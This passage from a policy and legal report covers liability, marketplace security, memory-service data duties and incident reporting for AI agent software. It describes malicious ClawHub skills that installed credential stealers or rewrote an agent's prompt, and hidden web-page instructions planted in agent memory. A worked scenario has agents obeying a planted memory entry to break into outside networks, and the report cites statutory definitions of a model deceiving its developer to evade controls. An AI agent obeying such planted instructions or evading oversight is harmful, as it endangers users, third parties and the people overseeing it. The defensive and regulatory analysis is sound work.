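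Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reach the same conclusion through a different comparison. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes their proposal to classify AI systems as medieval English law classified animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Dogs had owners, foxes had none, and people hunted wolves because they were dangerous and beyond control. An open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed would be classed with foxes. The agent in the example is closer to a dog because the IT firm owns it, even though other people supplied most of its parts.

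The opposing view is that negligence is already the right standard. SC Media's columnist argues that no model can resist every attack, so requiring perfection would stop anything from shipping. He would hold vendors responsible for known and foreseeable failures that they chose not to address, and companies responsible for giving an agent broad access with no monitoring. He would also end blanket "as is" disclaimers for commercial AI. At the Caucus discussion, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, likewise saw existing law as a starting point, saying that lawyers are coming for "your company" rather than the model.

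Weil's argument about proof is persuasive for frontier labs but much less so for scaffolds. The maintainer's code is public, and an expert can test whether a date or a prompt would have prevented the accident. Reasonable care is also not hard to define for a script that touches other people's computers. Weil counts OpenAI's solvency among the reasons a suit against it is practical, but a scaffold case often lacks a defendant who can pay. Strict liability wouldn't help the web host collect from a volunteer who can't pay.

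The Caucus panel discussed a compulsory insurance scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on insurance for nuclear accidents. An insurer could price a policy for the IT firm from its client list and the permissions it gives its agents. It's hard to see how an insurer would price one for the maintainer, who doesn't know how many people run the harness or what they use it for.

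## Security and data duties of marketplaces and memory services

The network-checking skill damaged the web host by accident, but early in 2026 attackers uploaded hundreds of skills made solely for theft to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. No law specified how to run a skill registry safely, and most of the precautions a careful operator would now take are based on what went wrong at ClawHub.

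### What happened at ClawHub

The security company Snyk (2026) reports that daily uploads to ClawHub rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February. Publishing required only one instruction file and an account more than a week old, and no marketplace tied publications to a verified identity, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

Koi (2026), another security company, audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. A single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of them. These skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and software updaters, and 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool.

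A typical ClawHavoc skill had a professional description and a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install a helper program first. On Windows, the helper came in a password-protected archive because virus scanners can't look inside one. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command into the terminal. Either way, the user, or an agent following the instructions, installed a program that stole passwords and keys, even though the skill itself often contained no malware.

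The other six skills worked differently. Two contained a working search tool for a prediction market, with a backdoor that opened when somebody ran a search. Three included a fake login program, and one, a supposed weather tool, sent the agent's configuration file to a stranger.

The fake prerequisite remained the usual method, appearing in 607 (86.3%) of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected from ClawHub. A few skills attacked the agent itself. One helper script rewrote the agent's prompt to make spreading the skill one of the agent's goals.

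Counts of malicious skills vary a lot. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the security firm Antiy attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed by hand, but its researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) records the registry's own automated verdicts.

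| Count | Date | Malicious | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | Not given |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 206 | 67,453 |

The 12% and 0.3% shares measure different things, so they don't establish a decline. Koi's researcher checked every finding himself, whereas the May verdicts came from a language model that judged only the latest public versions, after months of removals. Koc and colleagues decline to estimate how common malicious skills are.

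### What the operator changed

OpenClaw first let signed-in users report skills, according to The Hacker News. Later in February it began sending every upload to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. ClawHub computed a fingerprint of the files and looked for an earlier result. If there was none, VirusTotal analysed the whole package, and a language model summarised what the code did. ClawHub then approved the skill, attached a warning or blocked downloads. It repeated the scans daily, because a harmless skill can turn malicious later.

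OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can contain plain-English instructions for an agent to do something harmful without triggering any virus signature. In June it added SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner that looks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions. It also began publishing a Skill Card for each skill, stating what the skill does and who published it. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* that ClawHub verifies the card instead of relying on the publisher's description.

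By late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed SkillSpector, OpenClaw's own ClawScan and a scanner from Tencent. ClawScan evaluates the evidence and produces the verdict. VirusTotal wasn't on the list, and it is unclear whether the daily rescans continue. Each release gets a status, from Pass to Malicious, and a separate risk level for how much power it would have on the user's machine. OpenClaw has released ClawScan with its production settings, so outsiders can repeat the checks.

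### What scanning misses

The three scanners that ClawHub used in May rarely flagged the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 82% had a flag from only one scanner. The counts from Koc and colleagues show what would have happened if the registry had blocked every skill that a given scanner flagged.

| Scanner used to block | Skills blocked | Blocked despite a clean verdict | Malicious skills missed, of 206 |
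|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 1,847 | 56 |
| Pattern matching on code and text | 4,434 | 1,355 | 180 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 13,633 | 192 |
| Any of the three | 35,600 | 15,273 | 50 |

Blocking every flagged skill would have removed over half the registry and still missed a quarter of the malicious skills. SkillSpector looks worse here than it is, because its flags are advice about how much authority a skill has, and a legitimate skill can need a lot. The verdicts are also an imperfect standard, since the model that gave them had received the scanners' results.

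Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the new checks had let through. Two used the ClawHavoc method almost unchanged. A third hid its payload in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security firm had exposed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. A fourth, posing as a financial adviser, fetched a list of products from its publisher's website on every run and recommended them through links that paid the publisher. The fifth recruited agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency for a pump-and-dump scheme.

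Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, and its products now include Koi's, so this isn't an independent check on Koi. But OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

### A procedure for a marketplace

The evidence supports six steps for somebody in the marketplace operator's position.

1. Verify publishers, and limit how much a new one can upload. A cap of five skills in the first month would have held Antiy's twelve accounts to 60 uploads, although the attackers could have opened more accounts.
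2. Require each skill to declare the files, credentials and outside addresses it uses, and compare the declaration with the contents. A skill that loads instructions or data from its publisher's website needs a prominent warning or a ban, because the publisher can change its behaviour without uploading anything.
3. Give every upload a permanent version number and scan every version. On skills.sh, the directory Vercel runs, attackers kept copies of real skills clean until they had gathered installs and then added instructions to steal credentials, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*.
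4. Have people review the disputed cases, and fail any file that the scanner can't read. ClawHub already rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because Tencent's scanner can't inspect them.
5. Revoke malicious versions on users' machines as well as in the registry.
6. Make sure that a record exists of what each skill did.

Marketplaces can afford human review only if automated checks first select which uploads need it. At 500 uploads a day and ten minutes each, reviewing everything would take ten people working full time. Reviewing only the 38% of uploads that ClawHub's automated check rated suspicious in May would take four.

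Current practice is weakest on revocation. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills.sh listings within 12 hours, but anyone who had installed a copy had to delete it by hand. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes hiding and revoking listings on ClawHub's public pages but does not mention disabling installed copies. Users can check an installed skill against the registry with OpenClaw's "verify" command, but they have to remember to run it.

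A harness could do this automatically by downloading a signed list of revoked versions and refusing to load anything on it. A ClawHub-style fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so a list of 10,000 revoked versions would take about 320 kilobytes. If the harness fetched the list every hour, a revoked skill would stop within an hour on any machine that was online. Downloading the whole list also keeps the operator from learning which skills each person uses. A person should confirm each entry, because a mistaken one would break working agents everywhere. Users would still need to know what the skill had done, since disabling it doesn't recover a stolen password or undo a change to the agent's prompt.

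*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) proposed a similar list in March. Marketplaces would verify publishers' signatures, disclose each skill's access in plain language, restrict risky actions by default, give users a readable activity history, maintain a working kill switch, and remove abusive skills within a stated time while notifying the people affected. They would also publish the share of skills with verified publishers and clear disclosures, and the time they typically take to disable a bad skill. Bouzoukas would judge a marketplace by whether it can show from its own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped.

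ClawHub couldn't pass that test however well OpenClaw ran the registry, because skills run on the user's machine and ClawHub has no record of what they do there. The kill switch and the activity history have to be in the harness, which executes every tool call and could log the skill's version, the files it opened and the addresses it contacted. Such a log would have helped the web host trace the overwritten files to one test in one script. A marketplace therefore needs the harness maintainer's cooperation to meet Bouzoukas's duties, and it could make that cooperation a condition of connecting to it.

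None of these steps would stop the network-checking skill, because its publisher is honest, its permissions match its purpose, and a ClawHub audit mainly checks whether a skill's contents fit its description. A registry can choose to go further, as ClawHub did when it rated a browser skill malicious for openly promoting ways past bot detection, even though the skill didn't need to harm the person who installed it. But that was ClawHub's own policy, and no law on marketplaces requires a registry to assess how much capability a skill adds.

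### What platform law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act treats a registry that stores other people's skills as a hosting service if it normally runs for remuneration, which can come from sponsors instead of users. The marketplace operator probably qualifies. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it knows. Every host, however small, must give people a way to report illegal content and explain removals to the publisher. Platforms with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover must also offer appeals and suspend repeat offenders.

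The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, so it didn't require ClawHub to scan uploads, but it protects hosts that scan voluntarily. The rule closest to Bouzoukas's proposals covers platforms where consumers buy from traders. These platforms must collect each trader's identity and notify people who bought an illegal product in the previous six months. The rule probably doesn't cover free skills from volunteers, it exempts small platforms, and it doesn't extend to installed copies.

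In the United States, Section 230 imposes no duties on a marketplace. It shields the operator from most claims over uploads and protects good-faith removals. It could leave the operator unprotected against claims over an inaccurate Skill Card, because the operator wrote the card, and it might not cover a failure to warn users. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court let a failure-to-warn claim proceed against a website that allegedly knew two men were using it to find victims.

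### When the Cyber Resilience Act applies

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for any "product with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. A harness clearly fits this definition, but the Act covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

The Act covers remote processing only if the product's manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. If customers reach the harness company's agent only through a web browser, the Act probably doesn't apply, though EU rules on cloud providers might. Once the company ships an editor extension that relies on its servers, the extension and the server software together are a product. Likewise, the memory company's hosted service alone is probably outside the Act, but if customers install a plugin, the Act would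 also cover the storage and retrieval behind it. Making the plugin open source wouldn't change this if it serves as a route to the paid service.

| Party | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| The maintainer | Outside, without commercial activity |
| A foundation supporting the harness | Probably an open-source steward |
| The memory company | Manufacturer, if customers install its software |
| The skill publisher | Outside |
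| The marketplace operator | Outside for hosting alone; a distributor if it supplies software commercially |
| The harness company | Manufacturer, if customers install its software |

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must assess security risks, ship secure default settings, list the product's main components and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The manufacturer of a harness with monthly releases can usually limit support to the latest version, provided users can upgrade free. Manufacturers must also check the components they build in, including open-source ones. A company that sold a product based on OpenClaw would therefore have to examine OpenClaw's defaults. The security company HiddenLayer found early this year that an OpenClaw agent had access to the whole system unless the user turned on a sandbox, The Hacker News reported.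 An assistant that controls household devices may need a stricter assessment, because the Act lists smart home virtual assistants among its "important" products.

The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products already on sale.

An open-source software steward is a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation looks like one, since Microsoft and others build on its code. A steward must document a security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with authorities and, as far as it is involved in development, report exploited vulnerabilities. It doesn't certify the software, and authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act. A lone maintainer has even fewer duties, because a steward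 has to be a legal person. Moving a project into a foundation helps protect its maintainer from lawsuits but brings modest security duties.

### Who answers for the data in an agent's memory

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A business that connects its agent to the memory company's service is normally the controller, and the memory company is its processor. Their contract must limit the memory company to the customer's instructions and require it to delete or return the data when the service ends. The lab whose rented model writes the summaries is a further processor, which the customer must authorise.

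The memory company becomes a controller if it uses the entries for its own purpose, such as training an embedding model for all its customers. It may also be the controller when it sells directly to private individuals, because it decides what the summariser extracts and how long entries last. A person who keeps an agent's memory files at home for private use is outside the GDPR, and so is the maintainer, who processes no personal data.

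Personal data includes opinions about a person. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, so an agent's note that a named employee "needs more supervision" is also personal data. A note that a certain router accepts its factory password is not personal data, so data-protection law gives nobody a right to see or delete it, even though it might help an intruder.

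#### Access and erasure after merging

Suppose a firm's agent reads three messages. The Leeds office wants invoices by email, Priya in Leeds is on sick leave until March, and Tom is approving payments in the meantime. The memory service condenses them into one entry, "Leeds: invoices by email; Tom approves until March because Priya is ill". A monthly summary later adds that "Leeds is short-staffed until March". Priya asks the firm for a copy of her data, then asks it to delete the data.

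A search for Priya's name would miss the monthly summary, though any colleague would know whom it describes. To answer her request reliably, normally within a month, the service needs a record of which sources went into each entry. It can then delete the message about her and rebuild the merged entry from the other two sources. It has to repeat this for everything built from that entry, including the embeddings, which still carry traces of the deleted text. It must also delete any entry with no remaining sources. Employment law may require the firm to keep sickness records, but the firm would struggle to explain why it needs them in an agent's memory.

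This method requires the original messages, but the GDPR's rule against keeping data longer than necessary gives the company a reason to delete them. A simpler design stores one fact about one person in each entry and combines entries only when the harness assembles the context. This uses more of the context window, but the company can then erase a person's data mostly by deleting whole entries.

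Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, ask how people would know what an agent had inferred about them from other people's conversations, how they could correct it, and whether deletion would extend to every backup. The GDPR gives people in the EU rights to information, correction and erasure, so the open question there is mostly whether memory services can honour them. California's privacy law grants similar rights against businesses above certain thresholds. Frazier and Joseph also want users to be able to move their memories to a rival agent. But the GDPR's portability right covers data that a person provided, and regulators' guidance excludes inferences, which are probably the most useful part of a long-standing memory.

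#### Separation between customers

A memory service may store many customers' entries in one database, and a similarity search alone will return the closest text regardless of who owns it. The service should restrict each search to one customer before ranking results. It should take the customer's identity from the login, never from text the model wrote, because a hidden instruction could make the model request another customer's records. The company can test this at every release by storing a distinctive fake entry for one customer and searching for it from other accounts.

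#### Planted entries

An attacker can plant a memory without access to the database. In one attack that The Hacker News describes, a web page contained hidden instructions. When a user asked OpenClaw to summarise the page, the agent copied the instructions into one of its own workspace files and then waited for commands from the attacker's server.

A memory service can reduce this risk by storing the origin of each entry and never treating text from a web page or a stranger's email as an instruction. The source records that make erasure possible also help the service clean up after an attack, because it can use them to find every entry that came from the hostile page and everything built from those entries. Filtering will miss some attacks, so a harness should still ask the user before taking a risky action based on a remembered instruction.

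Attackers can also target the memory software. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reported that somebody published malicious releases of MemOS, an open-source memory system for agents. In its OpenClaw plugin, the malware ran at startup and at every memory recall, and it exposed users' prompts and credentials. The plugin releases came from an account that had previously published legitimate ones, so checking the publisher's name would not have helped. But the releases bypassed the project's usual build system, so a registry that accepted releases only from that system would have stopped them. Since prompts often contain personal data, a business that installed the plugin may have had to report a data breach of its own.

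## Reporting an incident when someone else made the model

A harness author or memory company may learn days before the model's developer that an agent has harmed somebody. But the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require reports only from the developer, and only for a narrow class of events. A harness author is more likely to have to report under EU security law, which sets a first deadline of 24 hours.

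### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury;
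- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm, so most near misses don't count. The fourth doesn't require harm, but it covers only deception of the frontier developer, so it would not include an agent that hid its actions from the harness company or from its own user. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee expected the reporting system to track "severe or high-risk events", which is much broader than the definition.

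The EU definitions are wider. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers two kinds of security event. An actively exploited vulnerability is a weakness in a product that, according to reliable evidence, a malicious actor has used in someone's system without permission. A severe incident is one that harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could let malicious code run on a user's systems. Some near misses count as severe incidents because the definition includes events that could cause harm.

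### Who must report, to whom and by when

| Law and who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Example parties it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | None, or the harness company on the combined reading |
| New York, frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 | Same | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | Same |
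| Illinois, frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 | Same | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred | Same |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | Same |
| EU AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models | Serious incident | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | None |
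| EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The harness company, if its agent is high-risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers | Actively exploited vulnerability | National security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for details, final report 14 days after a fix is available | The memory company and harness company, if customers install their software |
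| Same | Severe incident | Same | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report a month after the second | Same |
| GDPR, data controllers | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Any party that is a controller; a processor must tell its customer without undue delay |

(The combined reading counts the base model's computing toward a fine-tuner's total.)

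The maintainer, the skill publisher and the marketplace operator have no duty to report an agent's misconduct under any of these rows, unless it also involves a breach of personal data they control. A foundation that runs the maintainer's project has limited duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. The high-risk row should have little effect before its rules start to apply in December 2027. The two Cyber Resilience Act rows have applied since 11 September 2026. Authorities can't fine a small company for missing the 24-hour warning, but they can fine it for missing the later steps.

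Labs that signed the Code of Practice have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard. A lab that serves all three states will in practice work to the 72-hour limit.

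A scaffold author who reports an incident to the lab can start the lab's 72-hour reporting period. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that period begins when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. An email giving the time, request identifier, command and injury would probably supply those facts, but one saying only that an agent "did something strange" probably wouldn't.

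### What to do first

1. End the sessions that may still be doing harm. Blocking new ones isn't enough, because a session under way already has the bad entry or skill in its context.
2. Copy the evidence before cleaning up. That means the exact context the model received, every tool call with its result, the versions of the model, harness and skills, and the history of each memory entry. An expert can't rerun the event without them.
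3. Warn people in the order in which they can prevent more harm. If somebody's life is at risk, emergency services come first, followed by whoever runs other affected agents, the outsiders under attack, and then the lab, which can search its other customers' requests for the same pattern.
4. Revoke whatever the agents can still use, such as passwords, access keys and scheduled tasks. A bad skill also needs revoking on users' machines.
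5. Write down when each party learned of the incident, and work out the deadlines from that.

A maintainer who runs nothing for users can only publish a warning and a fixed release, and ask users to keep their logs.

### One planted entry, hour by hour

In late January 2027, an attacker publishes a web page of invoice templates with a hidden instruction for agents. Agents belonging to 212 of the memory company's customers read the page. For each customer, the memory service condenses the page into an entry that tells the agent to check a company's network before invoicing it and to send the results to a certain address. The memory company's plugin, which customers install, doesn't mark the text as coming from a stranger. Some agents then use the skill publisher's network-checking skill on companies their users do business with.

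All times are UTC, starting on Tuesday 9 February.

| Time | What happens | Deadline it starts or meets |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | A freight company tells the harness company that an agent on its servers signed in with a factory password and copied files | |
| 09:35 | The harness company finds the run, ends that customer's sessions and copies the logs | |
| 10:20 | It finds the same remembered instruction in 13 other customers' sessions, ends them, and stops reading from the memory service | |
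| 10:40 | It phones the memory company | Cyber Resilience Act clock starts |
| 11:15 | The memory company finds all 212 copies and hides them from retrieval without deleting them | |
| 12:00 | It warns the 38 customers whose agents received the entry, then the other 174 | |
| 12:30 | The harness company warns the 31 outside organisations in its own logs | Any data-breach clocks start for them |
| 13:00 | The memory company sends the lab the entry and the times of retrieval | The lab's clock starts |
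| 14:00 | The marketplace operator and maintainer publish warnings | |
| Wednesday, 10:40 | | Memory company's early warning due |
| Friday, 10:40 | | Its fuller notification due |
| Sunday, 13:00 | | Lab's five-day limit, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 25 February | | Memory company's final report due, if it shipped a fix on 11 February |

The harness company should have phoned at 09:35, when it first saw that the instruction came from memory. Agents on other harnesses could still retrieve the entry during the next 65 minutes.

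Language models in general have trouble telling instructions from other text, but that would be a weak reason for the memory company to claim that its plugin has no "vulnerability" and miss a 24-hour deadline. The plugin discarded the one fact that would have let a harness treat the entry as untrusted, and the event probably qualifies as a severe incident anyway. The Act also requires the company to tell affected users what happened and what they can do about it.

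The memory company's warning email to customers can spread the attack if it quotes the planted instruction, because a customer's agent may read the email and store the instruction again. It is safer to identify the entry by its number and creation date and put the text behind a login. Customers also need to check their agents' own files, because an agent may have copied the instruction there.

#### Which records each party holds

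| Party | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | The text each model received and the commands it wrote | Whether a command ran |
| The harness company | Each tool call, its target and its result | Where a memory entry came from |
| Users of the maintainer's harness | The same, on their own machines, if logging was on | Other users' runs |
| The memory company | Each entry's source, creation time and retrievals | What the agent did next |
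| The marketplace operator | The skill's files and versions | Who ran it, and on what |
| The skill publisher | The skill's source code | Everything after download |

Of the 38 customers, 14 used the harness company's agent, 17 ran the maintainer's harness with the lab's model, and seven ran that harness with open-weight models. The lab could therefore identify 17 customers from their agents' requests, and the harness company could identify 14. Only the memory company's retrieval log covers all 38. The customers' agents probed 90 outside networks and got into six, but 59 of the 90 appear only in logs on customers' own machines, so the warning should ask customers to send back the addresses of those networks.

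To trace one attack from start to finish, an investigator has to match the records of all three companies, or of two and a user. This is much easier if the harness attaches the same random identifier to the memory request, the model call and the tool call. The records also disappear at different times. Labs often delete customers' requests within about a month, and some customers pay to have nothing stored, so the memory company should ask the lab at 13:00 to keep the relevant requests.

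### Why no state has to hear about it

Suppose the six break-ins cost their victims $1.4 million. That is far less than the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk, nobody was hurt, and no one touched a model's weights. The agents didn't deceive the lab, since they followed an instruction in plain text. None of the four kinds of critical safety incident occurred, so the lab owes no report to California, New York or Illinois, even though its model helped break into other companies' networks without supervision.

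The attack on Hugging Face is an example of this gap. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law also didn't cover the later disclosures that models from Anthropic and Meta had entered outside organisations' systems. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

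OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. It wants developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. As worded, the proposal would cover an escape like the one in July, but it would not cover the agents in the example because they were in ordinary use by customers.

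The answer would change if one of the 90 networks belonged to a hospital and a patient died because the probe disabled a monitor. The lab would then have to decide whether it had lost control of its model, which the statutes don't define. An agent obeying a stranger's planted instruction is outside the control of both its developer and its user, so I think this would count. The lab would have 72 hours to report the incident in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if other patients were still in danger. The memory company would still not have to report anything to the states.

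### Where an author can report voluntarily

California already lets members of the public and frontier developers report critical safety incidents confidentially, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Under the statute, a report should include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. New York and Illinois must set up similar channels. In all three states, officials must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

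A scaffold author can use these channels for a borderline event, and should state which part of the definition is in doubt. The report might become public, however. California exempts "a report of a critical safety incident" from its public records law, but it isn't clear that the exemption covers a report of an event that turns out not to be one. Officials may pass reports to other agencies, and the New York State Legislature told its new office to consider sending them to the attorney general. None of the three laws protects people who report voluntarily from liability for what their reports reveal. An author who may be at fault should talk to a lawyer before reporting, but shouldn't delay warning customers and victims.

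In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among California's open design choices, and they want the state to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. From 2027 California will publish anonymised yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). An event below the threshold for a critical safety incident may never appear in them, however many companies it affected.

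In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone, including a lone maintainer, report vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses to a national response team or ENISA. The Code of Practice also asks labs to make it easier for downstream companies and users to report serious incidents to them, so a lab that signed it should have an address where the memory company can send its 13:00 message.

Other schemes accept a narrower range of reports. A software flaw can get a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and a maintainer whose code is on GitHub can request one there. The flaw in the memory plugin would qualify, but the planted entry would not, because it is data. The AI Incident Database takes public submissions about harms and near harms involving AI. These usually cite a news article or other published account, so the database is more useful after disclosure than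 during an emergency. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, collects reports of attacks on AI systems and shares anonymised versions.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Members share information on exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to or manipulation of frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The planted entry might fit the second category. The memory company isn't a member, so it would have to rely on its lab to pass the warning on. Few details of how the agreement works in practice are public.

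## What an author of capability-adding software should owe

Suppose tests show that the skill publisher's network-checking skill raises an agent's success on a set of attack tasks from 10% to 35%. No frontier AI law requires the publisher to tell anyone, and the lab whose model the agent runs may keep relying on the 10% it measured itself. To close this gap, lawmakers would have to decide what triggers a duty, who bears it, and what it requires.

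*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) advised a California working group to consider how closely a trigger's definition tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly people can tell whether it covers them, and whether it stays accurate as technology changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) adds that a trigger should be easy to measure and shouldn't cover too many people.

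### Five triggers tried on the five parties

All the figures below are invented. The gain is in percentage points on the attack tasks, compared with the best free alternative.

| Party | Gain | Users | Yearly income | Runs or hosts it for others | Made for attack-type work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer | 2 | 200,000 | None | No | No |
| The memory company | 1 | 3,000 | $8 million | Yes | No |
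| The skill publisher | 25 | 4,000 | None | No | Yes |
| The marketplace operator | 0 | 2 million | $2 million | Yes | No |
| The harness company | 3 | 50,000 | $40 million | Yes | No |

Only the skill publisher has added much dangerous capability, and the marketplace operator is distributing it. A good trigger would apply to the publisher but not to the other three.

| Trigger | Catches | Wrongly catches | Misses |
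|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 15 points or more | Skill publisher | Nobody | The marketplace operator |
| Over 100,000 users | Maintainer, marketplace operator | Maintainer | Skill publisher |
| Over $10 million in income | Harness company | Harness company | Skill publisher, marketplace operator |
| Runs or hosts it for others | Memory company, marketplace operator, harness company | Memory company, harness company | Skill publisher |
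| Made for attack-type work | Skill publisher | Authors of harmless security skills | Marketplace operator, and any general tool with a large gain |

Measured uplift tracks the danger most closely, but someone has to run the test, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out in its appendix that this can only happen once the software exists. A law that bound only authors who knew their software's uplift would give them a good reason not to measure it.

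Uplift can also come from combining the work of several authors. Suppose the plain harness solves 10% of the tasks, the skill alone takes it to 18%, the memory service alone takes it to 14%, and the two together take it to 35%, because the agent now remembers which machines it has already probed. Separately, the skill and the memory service add 8 and 4 points, both well short of the 15-point line. If the harness company ships the two together, a test of its finished product would find the full 25-point gain, but if a user combines them, no author has crossed the line.

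The number of users is some guide to the risk of accidents, since a bug in a popular harness can hurt many people. It is a much weaker guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, which may need only one user. Income mostly shows who can afford to comply, so it works better for deciding how much a covered party owes than for deciding who is covered. Weil and colleagues suggest tiers of this kind, in which a small firm might have to report but not run evaluations.

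A company that hosts software can log what happens, fix a fault for everyone at once, or switch the software off, while the maintainer can do none of these for copies that users run themselves. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in Beijing, argues that responsibility should follow each actor's actual control over models, permissions and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. That is a sensible way to divide duties, but it doesn't show whether the software is dangerous. If hosting triggered the duties, the harness company could also avoid them by turning its hosted agent into a download.

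Intended use is easy to check because every skill has a description. A publisher could relabel a skill "network health assistant", but agents choose skills by reading those descriptions, so a misleading label makes the skill less likely to load when someone wants it. An intended-use check would still flag many harmless skills, so it works best as a filter for deciding which software to test.

A filter is necessary because testing every skill would be too expensive. A test with 60 tasks, three runs each, with and without the skill, takes 360 runs. Systems on ARC-AGI-2 cost $1.90 to $39 per puzzle, and at those rates the test would cost about $700 to $14,000 per skill. Testing all one million published skills would cost at least $680 million. If 1% of them describe security, chemical or biological work, testing only those would cost between $7 million and $140 million. The tester could start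 with the most widely installed. Weil and colleagues recommend a similar two-step design for models, with training compute as the first filter and capability tests as the complement. A skill uses no training compute, so the first filter has to be its stated purpose.

### A worked trigger, from 10% to 35%

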